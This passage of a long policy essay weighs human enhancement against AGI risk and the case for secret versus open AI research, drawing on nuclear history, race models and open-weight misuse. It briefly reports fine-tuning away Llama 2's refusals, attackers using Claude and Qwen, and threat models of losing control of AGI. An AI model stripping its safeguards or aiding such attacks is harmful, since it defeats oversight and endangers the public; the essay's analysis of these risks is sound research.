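Harris argues mostly against the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris calls this absurd. He points out that in 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. A nurse could also give 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps about as quickly as the gunman killed his victims. Vaccines take a long time to develop, but so did semi-automatic handguns.

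Persson and Savulescu answer that opportunities to kill are far more common than opportunities to save lives. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, while hardly anyone ever gets the chance to stop a bomber on a plane. They estimate that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years to save 300 million lives, and it had to reach every country. Releasing the virus at every major airport could kill as many people much sooner. They also argue that a life depends on countless conditions and that removing any one of them is enough to end it, whereas a rescuer who secures one condition leaves the others exposed. In the extreme case, someone could make worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that it will continue forever.

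Their argument is stronger in this exchange, but their conclusion also requires that new knowledge help attackers more than defenders. Even if harm has always been easier than help, each new discovery might narrow the difference. In 2011, for example, they described Ebola as a virus with no practical vaccine for civilians, because the American military's candidate worked in monkeys only within 30 minutes of exposure. American and European regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. This gives some support to Harris's expectation that cognitively enhanced scientists will produce vaccines in time, though they might not have eight years to respond to an engineered virus.

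### Folly, freedom and moral knowledge

Harris also objects that wickedness is not the most likely cause of disaster. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Moral enhancement would do nothing about incompetence, miscalculation or asteroids. Persson and Savulescu reply that they called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. The objection weakens the case for their remedy but doesn't refute their premises. It arguably makes the second premise more worrying, since careless people with powerful technology are also a danger. Cognitive enhancement might at least make people less careless, and Harris hopes it would reduce idiocy.

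Harris's objection about freedom starts from *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks doing good is a virtue only in someone who could have done otherwise. A treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would therefore abolish virtue as well as vice, and he says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. Persson and Savulescu respond with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to do good more often takes no freedom away. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can be completely effective, and some freedom to fall will remain.

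The dispute continued for years. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and prevents only the morally atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that denies people the choice to be good could count as a moral enhancement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that Harris is often inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters, and *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* concludes that his worries show only that altering people's emotions to improve their morals will sometimes be wrong.

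Harris's freedom objection attacks compulsory moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu recommend as the solution, but it does not contradict any of the five claims. If Harris is right and that solution is ruled out, their reason against cognitive enhancement holds permanently. He therefore needs a separate argument that the benefits of cognitive enhancement outweigh its dangers.

One such argument is that cognitive enhancement can itself make people more moral. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, and Harris credits education, legislation and public disapproval with reducing it dramatically over the past century. This challenges the claim that effective moral enhancement is far off. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but say that people often fail to do what they know is right, and that hostility to outsiders can return, as it did in Rwanda and the former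 Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Their reply is fairly strong because their argument depends on a small number of very dangerous people, and better education could greatly improve the average person without reaching most of those few.

### The dangers of not enhancing

Harris also argues against delay because people die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented, and they would go on dying while everyone waited for a moral enhancement that might never come. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese add that delaying cognitive progress would also delay moral enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu want first.

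This is close to Fenton's central objection in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Biological moral enhancement would require major scientific advances, and those may in turn require cognitive enhancement. Stopping research would rule out the remedy, while continuing it would increase the danger in the meantime. *The current debate* holds that Persson and Savulescu never answered this objection, and offers an answer based on "integrated neuroenhancement", which combines cognitive and moral enhancement. But Persson and Savulescu did give a partial answer in their reply to Harris, when they asked why cognitive enhancement could not speed up science while some of that science went towards moral enhancement. This removes the contradiction, but cognitive enhancement may then be ahead of moral enhancement for some time, and all that remains of the restriction is a request about how to spend research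 money.

Fenton also disputes how they weighed the benefits. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to take part. They considered the gain small because our quality of life is already high. Fenton replies that this is true only of the lucky. Someone with a serious disability, or a farmer whose crops keep failing, could gain a great deal. She adds, following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, that enhancement may have network effects, so that each enhanced person benefits more when others are enhanced too. On this view, it is a mistake to count the benefits as private and the risks as social.

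Persson and Savulescu later defended the comparison by arguing that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But Fenton's example of climate change suggests that not enhancing people could also lead to catastrophe, because enhanced scientists, economists and politicians might solve a problem that unenhanced people would fail to solve in time. If both options could threaten human survival, giving extra weight to catastrophes does not show which to choose. One would have to compare how much each option raises or lowers the total risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

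Philippe Verdoux takes this line further in a 2010 article in the Journal of Futures Studies. He identifies two limits on people's ability to deal with existential risks, one set by the type of problem and the other by its size or complexity, and argues that enhancement could help with both. The second limit applies when a problem has too many interacting parts for anyone to keep in mind. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) illustrates the first with the possibility that we are in great danger now, but that more time and more researchers would not help us understand the danger because the necessary theory is built on a concept that no unenhanced mind can grasp.

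Verdoux's argument is compatible with all five claims, because Persson and Savulescu said only that faster science is worse "in one respect". But the argument counts against turning that cautious conclusion into a ban. Its weakness is that nobody can estimate how many dangers lie beyond human understanding, whereas people already understand the danger of engineered viruses, which enhancement would make easier to create.

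### What drugs and devices can do

Both sides assume that enhancement would noticeably change the pace of science. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, survey methods ranging from education and mental training to drugs, magnetic brain stimulation, genetic changes, and computers that do part of the thinking. These methods are so different that a single rule for all of them would make little sense.

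Researchers usually report the effect of a drug in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. In 2020, the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled placebo-controlled trials in which healthy adults took a stimulant before a set of mental tests:

| Drug | Usual medical use | Average gain (standard deviations) | Where it would move an average person |
|---|---|---|---|
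| Modafinil | Narcolepsy | 0.12 | From the 50th to about the 55th percentile |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.21 | From the 50th to about the 58th percentile |
| D-amphetamine | Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | No reliable gain | No reliable change |

Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention by a little over 0.4 standard deviations, but other abilities by much less. Tests of this kind are a poor guide to how well a drug would help someone do research. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers these three drugs or a placebo and set them the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. The drugs made people try harder, but their efforts were less productive.

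Results for devices are mixed. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through the scalp, and found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Other researchers disputed how they had selected and combined the studies. In 2023, Shrey Grover and colleagues pooled about a hundred studies of a related method that uses alternating current, and reported modest to moderate improvements. Their participants included psychiatric patients and older people as well as healthy young adults. The best-known brain implants let paralysed people control a computer, which is treatment rather than enhancement.

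Small average gains can still matter at the extremes. On a normal distribution, about 0.135 per cent of people score more than three standard deviations above the average. If everyone gained 0.21 standard deviations, 0.26 per cent would score above that mark, nearly doubling the number of exceptionally able people. That would be alarming on Persson and Savulescu's view and encouraging on Fenton's. But the calculation assumes that the gain lasts, applies to general ability, and is as large for the ablest people as for everyone else, and these trials do not establish any of that. Present drugs and devices give little reason to expect much faster science, which weakens the case for either restricting or promoting them, so the serious argument is about stronger methods that do not yet exist.

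Regulation already holds enhancement back, though not because anyone decided that it was dangerous. Bostrom and Sandberg criticise a medical system built around disease, in which companies will find it hard to win approval for a drug that only improves the minds of healthy people. Companies therefore develop drugs for patients, and healthy people take some of them anyway. Fenton mentions drugs for Alzheimer's and attention disorders as possible "smart drugs". A law against enhancement research would therefore miss most of the relevant knowledge if it covered only projects openly aimed at healthy people, and would stop work on dementia if it covered everything relevant.

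### Keeping pace with machines

Some writers see enhancement as a defence against AGI, because people who could improve themselves as fast as machines improve would not end up at the mercy of more capable systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy collect several versions of this idea. Cade considered gradually replacing parts of the body with machinery, Turney proposed connecting AGIs directly to human brains so that the two would become one entity, and Warwick suggested turning people into cyborgs. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects brain–computer interfaces to come first, followed by tiny robots inside the brain.

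The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objects that the human part would soon stop mattering. A computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a combination of the two would hardly differ from a pure AGI. If the brain and the machine contribute equally at first, and the machine's contribution doubles every year, the brain supplies only about 0.1 per cent of the total after ten years. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but he accepts the objection and thinks the connection would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

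A brain that does only a small share of the processing can still have a large share of the control, just as a lorry driver supplies almost none of the lorry's power but decides where it goes. But keeping the brain in control slows everything down. If 5 per cent of the steps in a task have to pass through a brain working at its ordinary speed, the task can never run more than 20 times faster, however fast the machine becomes. An AGI with no brain attached has no such limit. People who wanted to compete with it would be under pressure to hand over more of the remaining steps, until de Garis's claim became true.

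How an artificial extension fits with the brain also matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that someone who gradually grew into an extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might stay roughly human and keep the same values. Connecting a brain to software that works quite differently could change those values. Bostrom has speculated that people might outsource so many skills to unconscious modules that they would no longer experience anything, and would outcompete those who refused, which would defeat the purpose of keeping pace.

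### Using a halt in AI to make people smarter

A more modest proposal is to make people clever enough to work out how to control AGI before anyone builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence and has suggested using the time to enhance human intelligence. The enhanced researchers would need to understand the machine well enough to design it safely, but they would not have to match its speed.

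The main difficulty with Yudkowsky's plan is time. Existing drugs are too weak, and children born through embryo selection or gene editing would need at least two decades to grow up and train as scientists. Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain a year or two. Unless someone finds a powerful method that works in adults, Yudkowsky's plan requires a halt at least ten times as long, which would have to stay in force while chips and algorithms keep improving elsewhere in the economy.

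The plan also requires restricting one technology that increases intelligence while promoting another. Whether that is consistent depends on why one fears AGI. Yudkowsky fears that developers will lose control of systems whose goals they do not understand. Enhanced people would still have human motives, would take years to grow up, and could not copy themselves onto thousands of computers overnight. Someone with his fear can reasonably treat the two technologies differently.

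It is much harder for anyone who accepts Persson and Savulescu's argument, because their concern is human motives. An AI system that did whatever its user asked would give the same few malicious people access to dangerous knowledge, probably sooner than any brain implant would. Their argument therefore applies to obedient AI at least as strongly as to enhanced people. A government could not consistently use it to restrict enhancement while racing to build AGI.

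Enhancement without a halt could also backfire. Suppose that AI is ten years away from being able to do irreversible harm and sixteen years away from being safe, which leaves a dangerous period of six years. If abler researchers doubled the speed of all the work, AI could do irreversible harm in five years and be safe in eight, so the dangerous period would shrink to three years. But it would start five years earlier, and developers would still do the same amount of risky work during it. With an enforced halt, the extra ability would go into safety research while dangerous systems stayed unbuilt. The halt would therefore give enhancement time to work and keep the enhanced researchers from bringing the danger closer. These researchers would also be very good at building AGI, so a government that had spent decades enhancing them would have to be sure that none of them was building it in secret.

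## The argument that secrecy blinds governments and firms

A government that suspects a rival of building AGI in secret has to guess how far the rival has got. Supporters of open research think such guesses are dangerous, and their argument has four premises:

1. Secret research hides progress.
2. Those who cannot see a rival's progress either race against an imagined rival or fail to prepare for a real one.
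3. Open research would let them see.
4. What they gain by seeing outweighs what openness gives away.

The third premise depends on whether published work shows how far a developer has got. The other three are about how secrecy affects people's judgment and what drawbacks openness has.

In April 2000, the futurist Jamais Cascio debated Bill Joy, who wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology, which he compared to nuclear weapons. In IEET's *Open the Future*, Cascio recalls answering that such a regime belonged to an older world order and that openness would work better. Both sides can use Joy's comparison, because nuclear physicists did stop publishing and historians have traced what happened next.

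### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and by February physicists everywhere could read about it. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb.

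Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked his colleagues to keep their neutron measurements from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in March and April 1939. By the end of April, two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, had written to the German War Ministry that the latest nuclear physics would probably allow a vastly more powerful explosive.

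American physicists gradually stopped publishing research related to nuclear fission. In 1940, Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. That June, two physicists in California still published their discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee through which American journals voluntarily withheld papers on uranium.

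German physicists also tested graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy may have helped keep them from using graphite, since Fermi's figure might have corrected them. But Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) reports that at least one German physicist blamed impurities in the graphite, and that army officials thought purifying it would cost too much.

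In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague announced in the American *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, when Flerov was an air force lieutenant in Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he found no response, and nothing on fission by the leading American physicists either. He concluded from their silence that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

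Flerov was right about the Americans, but his letter probably matters less to Soviet history than popular accounts suggest. A Soviet agent in London had already passed on a British report that a bomb was feasible, and nobody has shown that the letter was decisive. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942.

Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists normally published. Suppose he had put the chance of an American bomb project at one in five, and thought the journals would go silent nine times in ten if there was a project but only one time in twenty if there wasn't. By Bayes's rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the silence would raise his estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 per cent. AI companies keep methods back for ordinary commercial reasons. If they did so half the time even when they had nothing important to hide, the same silence would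 raise the estimate only to 31 per cent, with the other figures unchanged. Silence also doesn't show how far a project has got. Flerov could tell that the Americans were at work, but not whether they were one year from a bomb or ten.

### The German bomb

The Allies feared a German bomb before the silence began. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written with Szilard, warning that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. They told the British government that they knew of no German project but thought one quite conceivable, since all the relevant theory had been published.

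Germany did have a project, but it stayed small. Walker found that German and American results were roughly level in the winter of 1941–42. The German army then gave up control of the research because it expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war, while the United States began to build factories. Fermi's reactor achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, which no German reactor ever did. American investigators did not find convincing evidence of how little Germany had done until November 1944, when they captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

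British analysts had suspected earlier that Germany had no crash programme, partly because of what Germany still published. Peierls recalled in his memoirs that he checked the lecture lists of German universities and found most physicists teaching their usual courses in their usual places, which a crash programme would hardly have allowed.

Meanwhile the Germans underestimated the Allies. The British were holding ten German scientists at a country house called Farm Hall when news of Hiroshima arrived. The scientists had assumed they were ahead of the Allies, and several at first refused to believe the news.

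Both errors described in the second premise therefore occurred, one on each side, but secrecy does not fully explain them. The Allies first became afraid because of published physics and the known skill of German physicists, and secrecy only prolonged the fear. Continuing to publish might have calmed them, but it would also have given their reactor data to an enemy government.

### What else a blind rival may do

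The German army did not race to build an atomic bomb in 1942, partly because it did not know it had rivals. If its officials had heard about Fermi's reactor, they might have spent far more. Under the second premise, their ignorance was a failure to prepare. It was for Germany, but it left everyone else better off. So even if ignorance always harms the ignorant party, it may sometimes make a race less intense.

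Accurate information can also be dangerous. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describes a book by Kristin Lord, who argues that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest that disclosure would not settle, and that a strong state may attack another when it learns that the other is weak. With AGI, the weaker state might be the one to attack. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the work of the economist James Miller, who suggests that a country losing an AGI race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. Accurate information would prevent a strike based on a false alarm, but if the rival really was about to win, the losing country could use the same information to decide when to attack.

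These objections show that the second premise does not always hold, and researchers use formal models of races to try to work out when it does. The premise does seem to describe much of the current argument about AI. American officials oppose a slowdown because of what China might do, and the less anyone knows about Chinese research, the harder it is to show that those officials are wrong.

### Kantrowitz on the weapon of openness

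The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) defended the fourth premise in *The Weapon of Openness*, arguing that openness makes a nation stronger. His title comes from Niels Bohr, who said that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that adversaries would read this information too, but thought an open society would gain more than they would. As evidence, he pointed out that technology had developed fastest in the most open places, such as Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution.

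Kantrowitz's explanation uses Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. A new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, and this is much harder if the project is secret. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which protect somebody's prestige, political position or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political and the stronger faction wins. There will be more errors to find when the technical leap is larger.

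Kantrowitz thought secrecy also corrupts, because officials can use it to hide waste and advance their careers. Since such habits take time to spread, he believed a new organisation could keep secrets for a short time and still work well. He used this to explain why secrecy had succeeded in the Second World War.

Kantrowitz used an example from cryptography to argue that open research can show a government what its rivals might be able to do. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians. The agency feared that they would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or invent codes that even the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz answered that if a few outsiders could find what foreign agencies had missed, they might also find what the NSA had missed. He proposed cheap, unclassified programmes,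 kept apart from the secret ones, to give early warning of what an adversary might be able to do without the need for spying. He would still have kept some designs secret, such as those of the decoys that accompany nuclear warheads.

Critics have noted that Kantrowitz gives few examples. Private companies develop much of an open society's technology in secret and do not generally decay. Kantrowitz might reply that the market disciplines them, since he was suspicious mainly of work that neither the public nor the market could check. But the public and the market can do little to check an AI model that a company uses only internally.

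Cryptography is also evidence against Kantrowitz. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the idea, so an agency with a long history of secrecy could still do first-rate research. However, GCHQ made little use of the invention, while the published version came to protect most commerce on the internet. It is unclear whether secrecy does more harm each year, as Kantrowitz believed, or about the same amount. If the harm stays the same, a government might reasonably decide to accept it indefinitely.

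Using his argument to calm a race raises two further difficulties. First, Kantrowitz thought openness would strengthen the United States even if the Soviet Union gave nothing in return, but a side that publishes alone still cannot see its rival's work. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, early American proposals for handling the atom openly failed because openness was not what the Soviet government most valued. Second, Kantrowitz recommended openness because it speeds up progress. He named AI and genetic engineering among technologies whose military uses could be comparable to those of nuclear weapons. Someone who wants to slow dangerous research would consider faster progress a drawback.

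### Kokotajlo against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it publicly. He expects the leaders of the first AGI project to keep quiet for longer, while they use the system to automate their research. They would fear that an announcement could cause a public backlash, speed up competitors or lead the government to shut them down.

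A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects arguments in an AGI project to be just as serious, but to involve fewer calculations and more speculation. Kantrowitz's cherished errors are a danger here, because leaders who have approved a method for controlling the system will not want to hear that it failed. Kokotajlo also expects these leaders to let the president in on the secret, so that he will regard any whistleblower as a traitor.

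He used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race, and the winner might be whoever took the most risks with safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He says the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (Its leaders did tell a few senior members of Congress in 1944.) He also thinks he underestimated how dangerous it would be for a small group to hold so much power, since even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it.

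He thinks secrecy would blind the public, most legislators and outside scientists, but unlike the argument with four premises, he does not think it would blind the main foreign rival, China. Openness would therefore do little to calm the race with China, but it would also do little harm, since China would learn nothing new.

This is less convincing for rivals within the United States, because American companies do not spy on one another as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They are also probably not all going as fast as they can. Anthropic has since postponed a training run by at least six weeks, so at least one company could go faster. Anthropic might cancel the delay if it learned that a competitor had automated its own research.

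Kokotajlo also says he used to think of openness too simply, and he now wants something between secrecy and open weights. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems do not endanger people, and let employees criticise it in public. By the estimate in the AI Futures Project essay, this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into examining safety cases and looking for misalignment. Kokotajlo admits that the plan would help some bad actors learn things sooner, and says he is not confident about the particular policies. The researchers' access would need limits, because a rival could train its own model on the models'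 answers.

### Goertzel and Pitt's open-source proposal

Goertzel and Pitt would go much further and publish the code of an AGI while people were still building it. They cite Linus's law, a saying among programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In a closed project, outside theorists cannot look for specific flaws in the design, and few people check whether the finished program matches that design.

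Goertzel and Pitt respond to the danger of misuse by observing that terrorist groups make little use of the knowledge already public about many dangerous technologies, even though there are many such groups. They think this is because people who join these groups have rarely learned to turn published science into working systems. They admit they cannot say how much protection this gives.

Both of Goertzel and Pitt's points were more persuasive in 2012, when they wrote. Their own system, OpenCog, has explicit goals that a programmer can inspect, but the behaviour of a current model depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as code. Openness still helps, because outside researchers can run experiments on such a model, but finding a flaw takes much more than reading. A capable model also supplies some of the skill that terrorists lack, so the protection that Goertzel and Pitt describe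 will probably weaken as models improve.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom raises the most serious objection to the fourth premise. When every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers will then be close to the front, and the leader's margin will shrink.

Suppose that building and testing the controls for an advanced system takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do this work and still be first. If publishing its code has cut the lead to two months, the developer must either skip most of the work or let a less careful competitor overtake it. In general, a leader can add a safety measure and stay ahead only if the delay it causes is shorter than the lead.

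The same applies to measures that make a system less effective. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer well ahead of its rivals could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to improve its methods, but one in a close race could not.

More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three competitors and 88 per cent with twenty.

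Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. It is easier to fool oneself about a system's safety than about its abilities, because people usually notice quickly when a system doesn't work. Outside critics may therefore help safety research more than capability research. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. But safety research is already fairly open, so it may gain less than other AI research from further openness. And a company that publishes today but can stop whenever it likes has not credibly promised its rivals that it will share later.

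Bostrom's objection is strong against Goertzel and Pitt, who want to publish code, but weaker against Kokotajlo, because rivals can see how far a company has got without being able to copy its system. Bostrom says that openness about plans and capabilities is enough to help society prepare. He warns that openness about capabilities might intensify a race, but it would not remove the leader's technical advantage in the way that publishing code would.

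Still, learning that something works is a technical hint. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several difficult tests, and published its method. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, but after OpenAI's announcement it could be much more confident that the idea would work.

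### Misuse of open weights

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, after which the largest version rarely refused harmful requests.

Criminals and spies have used open models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on one dark-web forum used by child abusers, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. It said offenders could make such images on their own computers with openly available software. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen, to write its commands as it ran. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence,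 to hackers from Russian military intelligence.

Defenders of open models reply that these examples do not show how much harm the openness added. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for more.

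Defenders can also point to serious misuse of closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. But Anthropic noticed the attacks and banned the accounts, which no developer can do when attackers run the model on their own machines.

The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. That result does not apply to more capable models released since.

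Another reply is that developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models resisted extensive retraining on the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

There is also a political argument for openness, which Elon Musk made in an early case for OpenAI that Bostrom quotes. Musk argued that giving AI to as many people as possible would prevent a few from dominating the rest. This works only if people can defend themselves about as well as others can attack them. Bostrom's counterexample is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more people can make it, the more likely someone is to release it.

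These are arguments about who should have powerful AI. The argument that secrecy blinds governments and firms does not require open weights, because a government can learn what a model does by testing it under supervision.

### Whether restriction causes secrecy

Goertzel and Pitt worry that restriction would drive AGI research underground. They imagine an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AI is near. Some countries might then ban the research while others continued. A breach of an AGI ban would be much harder to discover than a nuclear test, which can be detected from a distance. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that a widely broken ban could be worse than none, because it would shift the work to countries that care less about safety. Miller, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, also fears that most countries would break a treaty if they could do so undetected.

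The history of biological weapons partly supports them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons research behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty gave it another reason to hide the work, but the programme was already secret. The Manhattan Project hid its work and OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, though neither atomic bombs nor large language models were banned at the time. Of the motives for secrecy that Kokotajlo lists, only the fear of a shutdown relates to restriction. Lifting restrictions would therefore leave most of the secrecy in place.

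A ban can even make openness easier. MacTutor's *Niels Bohr and nuclear weapons* includes a recollection of Bohr's campaign for an open world, which argues that outlawing nuclear weapons is the best way to get openness, because there must be official secrets as long as the weapons are legal. Under a ban, a scientist who revealed a weapons project would be reporting a crime instead of committing one. But this helps only where people can safely report their own government, which they could not do in the Soviet Union.

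Whether developers hide their work depends partly on whether a rule forbids the work or requires them to disclose it. Suppose a project is worth $10 billion to its owner, the fine for breaking the rule is $2 billion, and a hidden project has an even chance of discovery. Under a ban, obeying costs the owner $10 billion. Hiding the project costs $6 billion on average, because half the time the owner loses it and pays the fine, so an owner who cares only about money will hide it.

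Now suppose the rule requires only disclosure, and that this would cost the owner $500 million in lost advantage over competitors. Hiding would save that $500 million but lead to an average fine of $1 billion, so the owner will disclose. The fine and the chance of discovery are the same in both cases, and only the amount the owner loses by being honest has changed.

Laws of the second type already exist. The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

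A disclosure rule loses this advantage if officials use what they learn to stop the project, because an owner who reports honestly may then lose as much as under a ban. Amodei's proposed law could have this problem, because regulators might block a company's model based on the company's own risk assessment. A company that expected a bad result would have a reason to understate the danger, unless someone else could check the assessment.

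## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which competitors often take more risks when they know one another's progress. The argument against secrecy depends on their taking fewer. Researchers who have since changed the model's assumptions find that this knowledge makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

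### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

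The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, most pairs of teams differ in ability by more than that, so recklessness rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes them all.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium at three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain if it alone changed its choice.

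If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, the difference between *s* and (1 − *e*)*s*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

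If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can take precautions and still probably win, while a weak one has to take risks to have a chance. Balancing gain against loss in the same way gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

If every team knows every capability, only the two most capable teams matter. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth roughly *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e* and stays ahead.

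Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
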